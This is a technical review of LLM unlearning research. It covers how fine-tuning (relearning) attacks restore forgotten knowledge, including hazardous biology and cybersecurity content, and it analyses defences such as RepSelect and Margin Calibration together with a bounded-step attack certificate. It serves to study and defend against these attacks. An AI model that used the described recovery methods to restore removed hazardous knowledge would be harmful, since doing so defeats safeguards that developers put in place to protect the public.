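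Chen and colleagues tested how well the alignment gap and distance predict recovery by ranking 30 unlearned TOFU models on each score and on how much extraction strength returned. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less recovery. They report −0.78 for the alignment gap and −0.36 for distance. They report −0.74 and −0.10 when they exclude the models made by their own defence, which they designed around the same idea.

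The reported correlation for the alignment gap needs checking. Chen and colleagues print each model's scores, and recalculating from those for the 24 models gives a correlation of −0.10 for distance, as reported. But the printed alignment gaps give only about −0.27, and rounding could make that no stronger than −0.38. Unless the reported correlation used different scores, the alignment gap's advantage over distance is too small to mean much with 24 models. Chen and colleagues say that the alignment gap separates pruning from ordinary unlearning much better than it ranks ordinary methods against each other.

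The mechanism should work best when the attacker has only retain text, but the results are mixed there too. On the 3-billion-weight Llama, the attack with retain text raised extraction strength by similar amounts for NPO (0.026) and the paper's own defence (0.028), averaged over three forget sets. But the alignment gap was only 0.002% for NPO, compared with 3.5% for the defence, so something other than the placement measured by this score was protecting the NPO model.

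Comparing edits of nearly equal length gives better evidence. The model edited by selective pruning, at a distance of 120.1, regained 0.144 of extraction strength, while the one edited by Chen and colleagues' forget-retain pruning, at 122.8, regained 0.049. So the choice of weights made a difference that distance can't explain. Some of that difference may be due to damage, since the second model's utility was 0.366 and the first's was 0.499.

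Forget-retain pruning ranks the weights in each row of a layer, placing them higher if they are large and important for the forget set and lower if they are important for the retain set, then sets the top few percent to zero. In the table, this left utility almost a third below the reference's. Pruning only delays recovery. In a separate run with ten passes over the forget and retain sets, extraction strength reached 0.752, compared with 0.999 for RMU and 0.365 for the reference.

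### The attacker restores strong directions first

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* examines activations instead of weights. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and across many tokens these lists vary much more in some directions than in others. Principal component analysis finds the directions and orders them by strength σ, the standard deviation of the activations along each direction.

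The paper measured these directions on forget-set text in Llama-3.1-8B. A few held most of the variation, and unlearning by gradient ascent changed the activations mainly along those few. To see what a relearning attack undid, let h_o, h_u and h_r be a token's activations in the original, unlearned and relearned models. The recovery ratio along direction v is

$$\frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\,v\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,\,v\rangle}$$

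The ratio is 1 if the attack completely reverses the change and 0 if it leaves the change alone. It was often above 0.9 in the strong directions and much lower in the weak ones.

A single linear layer trained on squared error shows why strength should matter. Suppose unlearning has moved the layer's weights a distance u from their original values along one direction. Inputs have a typical size of σ in that direction, so the error in the output is about σu. The gradient multiplies this error by the input again, which gives σ²u on average. If c is the learning rate, each step shrinks u by a factor of 1 − cσ², and after T steps the share of the change that the attack has undone is

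$$1-(1-c\sigma^2)^T\approx 1-e^{-c\sigma^2T}$$

The number of steps needed to undo a given share is therefore proportional to 1/σ². The next table compares a strong direction with one a tenth as strong, taking c = 0.05.

| | Strong direction, σ = 1 | Weak direction, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share undone after 50 steps | 92% | 2.5% |
| Steps to undo 90% | 46 | 4,605 |

If unlearning had shifted the activations by 10 units along the strong direction and 1 along the weak one, about 13% of the shift's length would remain after 50 steps of fine-tuning. If the two amounts were swapped, 97% would remain. Ordinary unlearning produces the first pattern because the developer, like the attacker, trains by gradient descent, which moves the strong directions most. A companion theorem in the paper states that the squared shift from unlearning is proportional to σ².

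Both theorems simplify by assuming that activations respond linearly to small changes in the weights, that this response is about the same in every direction, and that the attacker's text has the same strong directions as the forget set. The linearity assumption becomes doubtful if either side trains for long. The proof of the recovery formula shows that squared gradients grow with σ² but states the exponential without deriving it, so the formula is better supported for the single layer above than for a whole language model.

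By itself, the formula implies that an attacker who trains for enough steps recovers everything. The paper argues that this may not happen in the weak directions. Strong directions tend to hold what texts on a subject share, so gradients from different examples add up. Gradients from related examples mostly cancel in the weak directions, which tend to hold details of individual texts. If this is right, more steps on related text won't help the attacker much there. The cancellation offers no protection against an attacker who has the forgotten text, because that text contains the missing details.

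### Unlearning in the weak directions

The defence in the same paper, minor component unlearning, removes the average activation and the strongest components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss mostly changes the weak directions. Adding only this defence to RMU barely helped on cybersecurity, lowering accuracy after the attack from 54.6% to 53.9%. It worked better in combination with MLP Breaking, which trains the MLP blocks to produce outputs unlike their original ones, and collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), which filters the strongest components out of the unlearning gradients.

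The paper then removed other sets of 32 directions instead of the strongest 32. All versions below use MLP Breaking with CIR, and the original model scored 57.6%.

| Directions removed before unlearning | Cybersecurity accuracy before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| The average and the strongest 31 | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| The next 32 | 19.6% | 36.9% |
| 32 random directions | 19.9% | 37.6% |

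Removing the strongest directions was the only change that helped, which is good evidence that direction matters. The paper often reports how much accuracy rises during the attack, and that rise fell from 17 points to 5.7. This overstates the improvement, because the improved version also started 5.7 points higher. The attacker's final accuracy fell by 5.6 points, and by 3.3 points in the same comparison on biology.

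*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) compared where unlearning and relearning change a model's weights. They simulated an attacker with 50 steps of fine-tuning and measured how much of the update fell in the strong directions they analysed. The 50 strongest accounted for 34% of that part of the update. For existing unlearning methods the share was between 33% and 41%, so the attacker naturally works on the changes that unlearning made. These strong directions also aren't specific to the forgotten subject. When they translated the directions for biology text into vocabulary, strong ones gave words such as "virus", "RNA" and "the", while weak ones responded to phrases such as "plasmid-only reverse genetics".

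Sondej and colleagues first briefly train a temporary LoRA adapter to bring out the unwanted behaviour, so that the unlearning gradient has something to act against. RepSelect then computes that gradient over the whole forget set, splits it into components, and shrinks the 512 largest to the size of the smallest of those 512. The developer applies the result in a single update, about 6% of which falls in the top 50 directions by the same measure.

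The RepSelect experiments covered three models and five forget sets. For a fair comparison, each method stopped once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a fixed small amount. After ten passes of relearning on held-out harmful text, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the forgotten answers was 4 to 40 times that of the best existing method.

That range is less impressive than it sounds, because some of the existing methods had achieved very little before the attack. On biology with Llama, only RepSelect produced meaningful forgetting within the limit, so an attacker had little to undo in the others. The test on text about animal abuse is better evidence about relearning, because the existing methods matched RepSelect before the attack. Fine-tuning then fully reversed their forgetting.

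Sondej and colleagues avoided TOFU and MUSE because both insert the knowledge by fine-tuning, so their results are a better guide to unlearning knowledge from pretraining than Chen and colleagues' TOFU scores. Sondej and colleagues also found that longer unlearning runs lowered the answer probabilities further before the attack but made the unlearning less robust to it. A developer who judges progress by the score before an attack would therefore run unlearning for too long.

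### Sentence form matters more than topic

Yoon and colleagues tested what the attacker's text needs to have in common with the forget set, and found that topic matters much less than the earlier BLUR benchmark paper had concluded. In BLUR, text closer to the forgotten subject brought back more. But BLUR's attacks trained for one pass over each text collection, and the collections differed in size, so some attacks had more steps than others. When Yoon and colleagues gave every attack the same number of steps and took its best result during training, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared.

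Yoon and colleagues then compared topic and form directly on TOFU. A Llama-2-7B model unlearned ten authors, and the test was whether it would give their full names when asked, for instance, about an author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. One attack used other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other used questions worded like the test questions but about authors in the retain set. To measure similarity of form, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other and converted the count to a score between 0 and 1. The same-topic questions scored 0.23 against the test questions, and the same-form questions scored 0.45.

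The same-form questions brought back more names than the same-topic questions with all three unlearning methods. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-form questions recovered names within a few steps of fine-tuning, while the same-topic questions recovered none, however long the attack ran. This is surprising because the same-topic questions contain the missing names. Part of the reason may be that they go in the opposite direction, from the name to a birthplace, and language models are often bad at reversing facts they have learned.

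The same-form questions also produced activations and gradients much more like those of the test questions. Answers in the forget set begin with a stock phrase such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. Yoon and colleagues traced the similarity to unlearning having raised the model's loss more on the stock phrase than on the name. In an invented example, suppose unlearning cuts the probability of the phrase from 0.9 to 0.001, but cuts the probability of the name after the phrase only from 0.9 to 0.6. The model then almost never gives the full answer. Once fine-tuning on questions about other authors restores the phrase to 0.9, the full answer has a probability of 0.54, although the attacker has taught the model nothing about this author.

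Similarity in form explains the earlier result with "Lorem ipsum" filler less well. The filler scored 0.18 for similarity in form to the Harry Potter test questions, and descriptive text about Harry Potter scored 0.19. Yoon and colleagues attribute the similar recovery from the two texts to these similar scores. But scores this low mostly show that neither text resembles the questions, so they don't explain why either text worked.

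Their defence has GPT-4o paraphrase the forget questions in many ways before unlearning, so that the model can't lower its score just by suppressing one stock phrase. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent on the paraphrases, the same-form attack recovered no names. Unlearning also did less damage to performance on retained authors, with a ROUGE score of 0.41 instead of 0.10. However, the attack kept the original wording, which the paraphrased forget set no longer shared. An attacker who also varied the wording would be a harder test.

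### Which explanations fit together

Sentence form, strong directions and the choice of weights may be parts of one mechanism. If all the forget questions follow the same pattern, their activations have a lot in common, which should show up as a strong direction. Retain text with the same pattern activates the same channels, so fine-tuning on it can move the weights those channels feed. Sondej and colleagues found that the 50 strongest forget directions in one layer also accounted for 36% of the variation on retain text. They now recommend computing the components on the retain set, which brings their method close to Chen and colleagues' rule of sparing weights that the retain set uses. Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA restores the names faster than full-parameter fine-tuning. This also fits, because a low-rank change may be enough to undo a block that lies in a few directions.

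Weight-space distance is harder to fit into this explanation. It can accompany robustness, as in the image classifiers, but the retain-only reference on TOFU is robust without it, and random noise increases distance without unlearning anything. An experiment could settle how much distance contributes by making edits of equal length to different weights and comparing only models with equal utility. Chen and colleagues matched length and utility in separate comparisons, but not both at once.

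The 1/σ² formula gives a more precise prediction that the published comparisons don't test, because they measure the effect of a chosen attack and not how recovery time depends on strength. A developer could test this by confining unlearning to directions of known strength and counting the steps until half of the change is undone. A direction a tenth as strong should take about 100 times as many steps. If recovery instead levels off and stays there, the argument about cancelling gradients is the better explanation, and the protection does more than delay recovery.

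To test whether stock phrases alone explain the recovery, the developer would unlearn a paraphrased forget set and the attacker would fine-tune on varied text about the same subject. Little knowledge should return if they do, but if broader directions matter, the subject's shared vocabulary should still bring it back. Deeb and Roger's results favour broader directions, at least for pretraining knowledge, because their attack recovered the held-out facts using multiple-choice questions even though they had unlearned plain text.

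## How can forgetting be measured as a margin?

According to Yin and colleagues, most unlearning methods push the correct answer down until it is no longer the model's top answer, but leave it much closer to the top than it would be in a model that had never seen the forget set. In their account, relearning works because fine-tuning has to raise the answer only a short way. Testing this explanation requires measuring how far the correct answer is below the top.

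### The answer margin

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The answer margin compares the correct token with its strongest competitor, using natural logarithms:

$$m=\log p(\text{correct})-\log\max_{v\neq\text{correct}}p(v)$$

The experimenter supplies the question and the correct answer up to that point, so an earlier mistake can't affect the result. In this invented example, the next token should be "Kuwait" and the vocabulary has only three tokens.

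| | Kuwait (correct) | Cairo | Amman | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.69 |
| Unlearned model A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | −2.48 |
| Unlearned model B | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.01 | −2.93 |

In the original model, "Kuwait" is twice as probable as "Cairo", so the margin is log 2, or about 0.69. A positive margin means that the model gives the correct token the highest probability. Models A and B give "Kuwait" the same probability, so an ordinary loss would be the same for both, but B gives a wrong answer a higher probability than A does, so its margin is lower.

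Most tokens in an answer are poor evidence of what the model has learned. After "The author's full", even a model trained on nothing about the author will predict "name". An average over all tokens would mostly reflect such easy predictions, so Yin and colleagues use only the position in each answer where the model's predictions have the highest entropy, −Σ p log p. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. It is 0.90 for the original model in the table, while probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would give 0.11.

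Averaging the margin at these positions over the forget set gives one number per model. The margin gap is the difference between the unlearned model's average and that of the retain-only reference:

$$\Delta=m_{\text{unlearned}}-m_{\text{ref}}$$

For example, a 1-billion-weight Llama model that had unlearned 20 TOFU authors with NPO had an average margin of −2.03, compared with −4.01 for the reference, a gap of +1.98. The strongest competitor was typically about 8 times as probable as the correct token in the unlearned model and about 55 times as probable in the reference.

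The entropy rule selects a position separately for each model, so the gap can compare different words of the same answer. The most uncertain position also may not contain the fact. For example, a model may be less sure whether an answer begins with "She" or the author's name than it is about the author's language. Yin and colleagues call the chosen position a proxy and justify it by noting that models with larger gaps tend to recover more of the forgotten content after a relearning attack.

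### What a negative gap means

A negative gap means that the correct token is, on average, further behind its strongest competitor than it is in a model that never saw the forget set, but the knowledge may still be in the weights. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token before turning the scores into probabilities. Subtracting 10 from the correct token's logit lowers its margin by 10 and leaves everything earlier in the network unchanged. Xu, Yue and colleagues similarly warn that small changes near the logits can distort token-level scores while the model's internal features stay intact.

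An unlearned model can also express the knowledge in other words. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used NPO on a small Llama model that had learned the sentence "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". The sentence's probability score fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but when asked about the author's language, the model replied, "She mainly writes in English."

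Li, Wang and colleagues call the cause the squeezing effect. Probabilities must add up to one, so any probability that unlearning takes from the exact answer has to go to other outputs, and much of it goes to those that were already likely. When they sorted the original model's alternative answers by probability, the most probable were also the closest in meaning to the forgotten one. A low margin on the exact wording can therefore mean that the model is now more likely to produce a paraphrase.

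### The margin cliff

Yin and colleagues measured the gap for 14 unlearning methods on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights (1B, 3B and 8B). In 41 of the 42 combinations, the unlearned model's margin stayed above the reference's, a pattern they call the margin cliff. The exception was gradient difference at 8B, where the gap was about −0.5 and the model had lost most of its general abilities.

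At 1B, the 14 gaps ranged from 1.68 to 3.87. The paper describes the models as stopping in a narrow band. That description fits the 1B models but not the 8B models, where the 13 positive gaps ranged from 1.3 to 7.4. The 42 combinations are not independent tests, because nine of the methods are NPO or related to it. At 1B, NPO and three of its variants had average margins within 0.11 of each other.

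The pattern is much weaker outside TOFU. On the news half of MUSE, 11 of 13 unlearned models had margins within 1.1 of the reference's, with no clear drop between them and the reference. Yin and colleagues conclude that the margin is less informative on long news passages. The cliff is therefore well supported for short answers about invented authors, but not yet for unlearning in general.

### Why training stops there

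Each step of unlearning pushes down the logit of the correct token. In gradient ascent the strength of the push is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so the push is strongest when the token is already improbable. Nothing stops the margin from falling. NPO multiplies the push by a weight, which *CALIBURN* (2026) writes as

$$w=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_0^{\beta}}$$

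Here π_θ is the probability that the current model gives the whole answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model does, and β is a setting. The weight starts at 1. With β = 0.1 and an answer of 20 tokens, it falls to 0.1 once each token has become 4.4 times less probable, and to 0.014 once each has become 12 times less probable.

The retain loss opposes unlearning because the forget and retain sets share much of their wording. About 44% of the distinct two-word sequences in TOFU's largest forget set also occur in its retain set. Making those words less probable in the forget set tends to make them less probable in the retain set too, which raises the retain loss. If the retain loss had a constant opposing gradient one tenth the size of NPO's initial gradient, training in the example would stop when each token was 4.4 times less probable, and further passes over the data would change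 nothing. With gradient ascent, the forget gradient would still be about ten times as large as the retain gradient at that point.

As *CALIBURN* points out, NPO's weight applies to the whole answer, not to each token. Heavy suppression of an opening phrase can therefore weaken the training signal on the name that follows it. This may partly explain why unlearning affected stock phrases more than names in Yoon and colleagues' experiments.

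### What the cliff theorem proves

Theorem 2 of Yin and colleagues rests on a short inequality between the margin and the log-odds of the correct token, log(p/(1 − p)). The other tokens share the remaining probability, 1 − p, so no single competitor can have more than that. Hence

$$m=\log p-\log\max_{v\neq\text{correct}}p(v)\;\ge\;\log p-\log(1-p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the three-token example, both unlearned models have log-odds of −2.94. Model B's margin of −2.93 almost equals this, because "Cairo" has nearly all the remaining probability. Model A's margin is −2.48, because two competing tokens split the remaining probability.

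The inequality holds for every answer, so it also holds for the averages. Let ℓ be the average log-odds at the chosen positions. The theorem assumes that wherever training on the combined forget and retain losses settles (formally, at any strict local minimum), ℓ is no lower than some floor ℓ*. Then

$$\Delta\;\ge\;\ell-m_{\text{ref}}\;\ge\;\ell_*-m_{\text{ref}}$$

and the gap must be positive if the floor is higher than the reference's margin.

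If the log-odds can't fall below some level, it follows in one line that the margin can't either. The paper assumes this floor exists and motivates it with the argument about fading pushes, but doesn't derive it. The floor should rise with the overlap between the two sets and with the weight on the retain loss. Comparing forget sets with different overlaps would test this, but Yin and colleagues report only one overlap, 44%.

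Measuring ℓ on a finished model removes the need to assume that training had settled. In 34 of the 42 combinations, ℓ was above the reference's margin, which proves a positive gap for those models. The other eight include NPO at 1B, where ℓ was −4.30 and the reference's margin was −4.01. The inequality was loose there because the strongest competitor held only about a tenth of the remaining probability. The 34 cases show how often the log-odds argument is tight enough to account for the measurements. They aren't extra evidence for the cliff, because the same computation gives the margin directly, and the margin was above the reference's in 41 combinations.

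Fading pushes also can't be the whole explanation. The argument applies to NPO and its relatives and to JensUn, which trains the model towards a target with almost no probability on the correct token. It doesn't apply to gradient difference, RMU or PDU (a method that flattens the model's predictions), whose pushes stay strong, or to UNDIAL, which stops at its teacher's flattened predictions. Yin and colleagues assume the floor for these four methods. Yet at 1B, the four methods stopped in the same range as the rest, and the log-odds test succeeded for three of them and failed for NPO. A more ordinary reason may be that developers choose training settings that leave a usable model, and the one model that crossed the cliff was no longer usable.

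### Margin Calibration

If fading pushes are the problem, a forget loss that keeps pushing should get past the cliff. Yin and colleagues built one, called Margin Calibration, which trains a LoRA addition to an already unlearned model for 80 steps. Its loss has three terms:

$$L=L_{\text{native}}+L_{\text{hinge}}+0.05\,L_{\text{KL}}$$

The native loss is whatever the original unlearning method used, with its own forget and retain terms still running. The hinge gives each answer token a target, which is the reference's margin for the same token. With g as the difference between the model's margin and that target, the hinge loss for one token is

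$$\tfrac15\log\left(1+e^{5g}\right)$$

Its push on the margin is 1/(1 + e^(−5g)), where g is the margin minus the target. This is almost 1 when the margin is 2 above the target, 0.5 at the target, 0.08 at 0.5 below, and almost zero at 2 below. The push depends on the distance to the target and not on the token's probability, so even a very improbable token gets almost the full push if its margin is far above the target. Because half the push remains at the target, training tends to move the margin below it.

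The KL term limits damage to other abilities. It compares the model's predictions with the reference's on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions unrelated to either set, and penalises the model for lowering the probability of tokens that are likely under the reference. Yin and colleagues avoided adding a second retain-set term because it would conflict with the hinge on words that the two sets share.

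Both new terms need the retain-only reference, which developers of large models can't afford to train. A second version uses the original model's margins as targets instead. The unlearned model's margins are mostly below those targets already, so the hinge contributes little and most of the training signal comes from the native loss.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) describes a different method, which lowers margins and then stops. It compares the correct token with the combined weight of its top few competitors. The loss stops acting on a token once its share of that group is safely below a chosen limit ρ, and training ends when enough tokens are below ρ. The probability of producing the forgotten answer word for word is then at most ρ raised to the number of such tokens. With ρ = 0.1 and 18 tokens below it, the bound is 10⁻¹⁸.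 Di Gennaro and colleagues say that this bound does not cover paraphrases. On TOFU, their Llama-2-7B model had a utility of 0.67, compared with 0.61 for the retrained reference, so lowering margins doesn't have to ruin a model's utility. However, their main experiments don't include relearning attacks, and their stopping point isn't tied to the reference's margin.

### When the hinge is strong enough

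Theorem 4 of Yin and colleagues gives a condition under which Margin Calibration can't settle above the cliff. Suppose that whenever the gap is at least δ, there is some direction in weight space along which the hinge's gradient is at least G_f. Let G_KL and G_nat be upper limits on the gradients of the KL term and the native loss. If

$$0.05\,G_{\text{KL}}+G_{\text{nat}}<G_f$$

then no strict local minimum in the region considered has a gap of δ or more. At a minimum all the gradients must cancel, but along that direction the other two terms are too weak to cancel the hinge. With invented values of 5 for the hinge, 3 for the native loss and 20 for the KL term, at least 5 − 3 − 0.05 × 20 = 1 is left over, so training can't settle there. If the native limit were 4.5, the theorem would say nothing.

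The condition on the hinge is a substantive assumption, because the gap is measured at each model's most uncertain positions, while the hinge acts on every token. A positive gap therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular token is above its target. In one recorded run, the size of the hinge gradient started at 12.2 and stayed above 5.4 until the model crossed. This is encouraging, but the run covers only one path through the region, and Yin and colleagues don't compare the gradient with measured values of the other two limits.

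Even if the condition holds, the theorem describes where training could settle, not where a run of 80 steps ends. It also doesn't determine how far below zero a model's margin will go, and the bound on attackers depends on that depth.

### How deep the models go, and at what cost

Yin and colleagues applied Margin Calibration to all 14 methods in five settings: three sizes of forget set at 1B, and the largest forget set at 3B and 8B. The gap ended below zero in 66 of the 70 cases. The other four cases all used UNDIAL and ended with gaps between +1.6 and +3.0.

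With the largest forget set at 1B, the mean gap was −30.8, but five methods ended between −43 and −96 while the other nine averaged about −5. The hinge can't easily explain the deepest gaps, because it barely pushes on a token that is already 2 below the target. The native loss is a likelier cause. In gradient difference, for example, it never stops pushing. The gradient difference model's gap of −91 means that the strongest competitor is typically about 10⁴¹ times as probable as the correct token, compared with 55 times in the reference.

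The main drawback is lower utility on TOFU. Utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores on material the model should keep, so a single score near zero brings it close to zero. When both measurements used the same evaluation program, mean utility fell from 0.27 to 0.11. The paper's headline figures are a fall from 0.44 to 0.11, but those two numbers come from different programs.

The loss of general knowledge varied more across methods. The next table covers seven of the methods at the 1B model size with the largest forget set. SAMNPO and CRNPO are variants of NPO designed to be more robust.

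| Method | Gap before | Gap after | Utility after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDU | +2.9 | −96 | 0.127 | 46.3% | 46.1% |
| Gradient difference | +1.7 | −91 | 0.109 | 46.9% | 38.1% |
| JensUn | +3.5 | −73 | 0.090 | 47.9% | 44.5% |
| NPO | +2.0 | −4.0 | 0.211 | 47.7% | 44.2% |
| SAMNPO | +3.4 | −2.0 | 0.031 | 47.5% | 25.6% |
| CRNPO | +3.8 | −0.9 | 0.040 | 48.0% | 28.7% |
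| UNDIAL | +3.9 | +1.8 | 0.207 | 47.6% | 46.6% |

CRNPO's margin barely crossed zero, yet its MMLU accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing. PDU's margin went about a hundred times as far past zero, and its accuracy hardly dropped. The size of the margin alone therefore doesn't explain the lost accuracy. Larger models mostly lost less, with 11 of the 14 methods lowering accuracy by no more than 3 points at 3B and at 8B. JensUn instead did more damage at the larger size, lowering accuracy from 66.9% to 23.5% at 8B.

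Stopping training earlier doesn't reliably preserve utility. The gradient-difference model's utility was zero even when training ended as soon as the gap reached −2. Two other changes recovered some of the lost utility. One weakened the hinge's push on tokens that the reference already predicts confidently, which raised utility by 0.03 to 0.08 for NPO, UNDIAL and CRNPO but lowered it for gradient difference and SimNPO (a version of NPO that doesn't use the original model). The other made the KL term four times as strong, which raised gradient difference's utility from 0.109 to 0.221. Yin and colleagues attribute that method's lost utility to the pressure needed for crossing, but this result suggests that the settings caused part of it.

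The last drawback concerns privacy. A membership test guesses whether a text was in the training data, usually from how confidently the model predicts it. Its AUC is the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random outside text, so 0.5 means the test is useless. At 1B, Margin Calibration lowered the mean AUC of a loss-based test from 0.85 to 0.17. But an AUC of 0.17 is as informative as 0.83, because an attacker can reverse the test and treat unusually low confidence as the sign of a forgotten text. Across five tests and 14 methods, the AUC's average distance from 0.5 fell only from 0.33 to 0.32. On the MUSE news data, it grew from 0.03 to 0.23.

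Other unlearning methods have the same problem. *MUSE* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, found that unlearning too much reveals membership just as unlearning too little does. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) describes the same conflict for developers who want to prove a deletion, because a change in the model large enough to serve as proof can also expose which texts were deleted. The retain-only reference has a margin gap of exactly zero, so a developer who pushes the gap far below zero to protect against relearning makes the model less like the reference it was supposed to resemble.

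## What does the bound for bounded-step attackers say, and how is it proved?

Theorem 5 of Yin and colleagues gives an upper limit on the margin gap after a relearning attack, and it holds for every attacker who moves the weights in steps of limited length. A developer who pushes the gap below zero needs such a limit to know how far an attacker could raise it again. Running relearning attacks can't provide one, because testing against known cases gives no guarantee about untested changes, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out.

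Guarantees of this kind were derived for changes to inputs before changes to weights. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived a lower bound on the size of any input change that alters a classifier's decision. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) computes such a bound by dividing the correct class's score lead over a competitor by the fastest rate at which that lead can change. Theorem 5 applies the same idea to an attacker who changes the weights, and the defender wants the correct answer to keep scoring below a competitor.

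### The statement

The attacker starts from the unlearned model and takes N steps. No step is longer than η times H, and the weights never leave the attack region, a bounded set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Under these conditions, the final margin gap is at most the starting gap plus a lift budget. The budget grows with the number and length of the steps and with how steeply the margin can rise inside the region. With θ_u for the unlearned weights and θ_N for the weights after N steps,

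$$\Delta(\theta_N)\;\le\;\Delta(\theta_u)+\eta NGH+\tfrac12 L\eta^2NH^2+c$$

Only the product ηH matters, so we can write s = ηH for the longest step allowed. In plain gradient descent, η would be the learning rate and H would be a limit on the length of the gradient, which a provider could enforce by clipping.

The other constants describe a smoothed version of the average answer margin. G is the maximum length of its gradient in the region. L limits how fast that gradient changes, so the gradients at two points a distance d apart differ by at most Ld. The largest error that smoothing can introduce is c = log(V − 1)/β. Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and β sets how closely the smoothed margin follows the real one. Llama-3 has 128,256 tokens, so β = 120 gives c = 11.76/120, or about 0.098.

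G and L are finite because the region is closed and bounded and the smoothed margin has no corners or jumps. However, the theorem gives no way to calculate G or L.

The assumption that the attack stays inside the region doesn't have to exclude any bounded-step attacker. N steps of length s can't take the weights further than Ns from where they started, so the developer can choose as the region a ball of that radius around the released weights, which contains every possible attack. The choice of region then only determines where G and L have to hold.

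The theorem also places no condition on the attacker's data or training loss. It covers attackers who have unrelated text or part of the forget set, and attackers who adapt each step to the results so far. It even covers someone who already has the held-out answers and trains the model on them directly, which would teach the model the answers rather than recover them. The guarantee is therefore broad but hard to obtain, because the margin has to start low enough to withstand direct training on the answers as well.

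### The proof

The proof first fixes the positions at which the margin is measured. The margin gap normally uses each model's most uncertain position, which can change during an attack. Suppose the margin is −6 at one word and −1 at another. A tiny change in the weights could make the second word the more uncertain one, and the measured margin would jump by 5 although neither word's margin had changed. A quantity that can jump like this has no limit on its slope. Yin and colleagues therefore use the positions chosen on the unlearned model throughout, so the theorem's final gap refers to those positions too.

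The margin also has corners, because it depends on the strongest competitor and a different token can take over that role. At one position, Yin and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation:

$$m_\beta=\log p(\text{correct})-\frac1\beta\log\sum_{v\neq\text{correct}}p(v)^\beta$$

A large β makes the most probable competitor dominate the sum. In the three-token example, unlearned model A gives the correct token probability 0.05 and its competitors 0.60 and 0.35. Its smoothed margin is −2.94 at β = 1 and −2.63 at β = 2, and at β = 10 it is within 0.001 of the real margin, −2.48. At β = 1 the sum is 1 − p, so the smoothed margin equals the log-odds from the cliff theorem.

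The sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most V − 1 times that term. Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

$$m_\beta\;\le\;m\;\le\;m_\beta+c$$

where m is the real, or hard, margin. The error reaches c only if all the competitors are equally probable. Averaging over the forget set preserves both inequalities.

A larger β would shrink c, but it would also increase the curvature of the smoothed maximum where two competitors are tied. The curvature there is β/4 with respect to the difference between their log-probabilities, or 30 at β = 120, so L would grow without limit as β did. Yin and colleagues therefore keep β fixed and carry c through the rest of the proof.

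Now take one attacker step δ from weights θ. A function whose gradient changes at a rate of at most L can rise above its tangent by at most half of L times the squared distance, a result that *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) presents as the descent lemma. Hence

$$m_\beta(\theta+\delta)\;\le\;m_\beta(\theta)+\nabla m_\beta(\theta)\cdot\delta+\tfrac12L\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

The dot product is largest when the step points along the gradient, and it then equals the gradient's length times the step's length. So one step raises the smoothed margin by at most Gs + ½Ls². The region's shape matters because L must hold along the whole line segment from θ to θ + δ, not just at its endpoints.

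Adding up N such steps gives

$$m_\beta(\theta_N)\;\le\;m_\beta(\theta_u)+NGs+\tfrac12LNs^2$$

It remains to return to the hard margin. After the attack, the hard margin exceeds the smoothed one by at most c. Before the attack, the smoothed margin was no higher than the hard one, so replacing it costs nothing, and c enters only once:

$$m(\theta_N)\;\le\;m(\theta_u)+NGs+\tfrac12LNs^2+c$$

Subtracting the reference's margin from both sides turns the margins into gaps, which completes the proof.

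### The certificate, with small numbers

The lift budget is everything on the right-hand side of the bound except the starting gap. If the starting gap is negative and its absolute value exceeds the lift budget, the final gap must also be negative. This is a certificate because it holds for every attacker in the class, including those nobody has tried.

Suppose G = 10, L = 20, c = 0.1 and the attacker takes 20 steps. All of these values are invented.

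| Longest step | NGs | ½LNs² | c | Lift budget | Depth 2 certified? | Depth 3 certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 2.12 | No | Yes |
| 0.02 | 4.00 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 4.18 | No | No |

With steps of length 0.01, a model whose gap starts at −3 ends with a gap no higher than −0.88. The theorem allows a model that starts at −2 to end as high as +0.12, so that model has no certificate, though an attack on it might still fail. Doubling the step length nearly doubles the budget, which leaves the model that starts at −3 without a certificate too.

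Making the starting gap deeper may not be enough to get a certificate, because the training that deepens it can also raise the lift budget. Yin and colleagues describe the budget as independent of the starting gap, and the gap doesn't appear in the formula. But G and L describe the region around one particular model, so they can change when training changes the model. If training pushes the gap from −3 to −30 and also makes the margin twenty times as steep, the first term of the budget grows from 2 to 40, and the model loses the certificate it had at −3.

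### Full-parameter fine-tuning

The same proof covers LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning. For the second, Yin and colleagues replace H with H_full, a limit on the length of an update to all the weights:

$$\Delta(\theta_N)\;\le\;\Delta(\theta_u)+\eta NGH_{\text{full}}+\tfrac12L\eta^2NH_{\text{full}}^2+c$$

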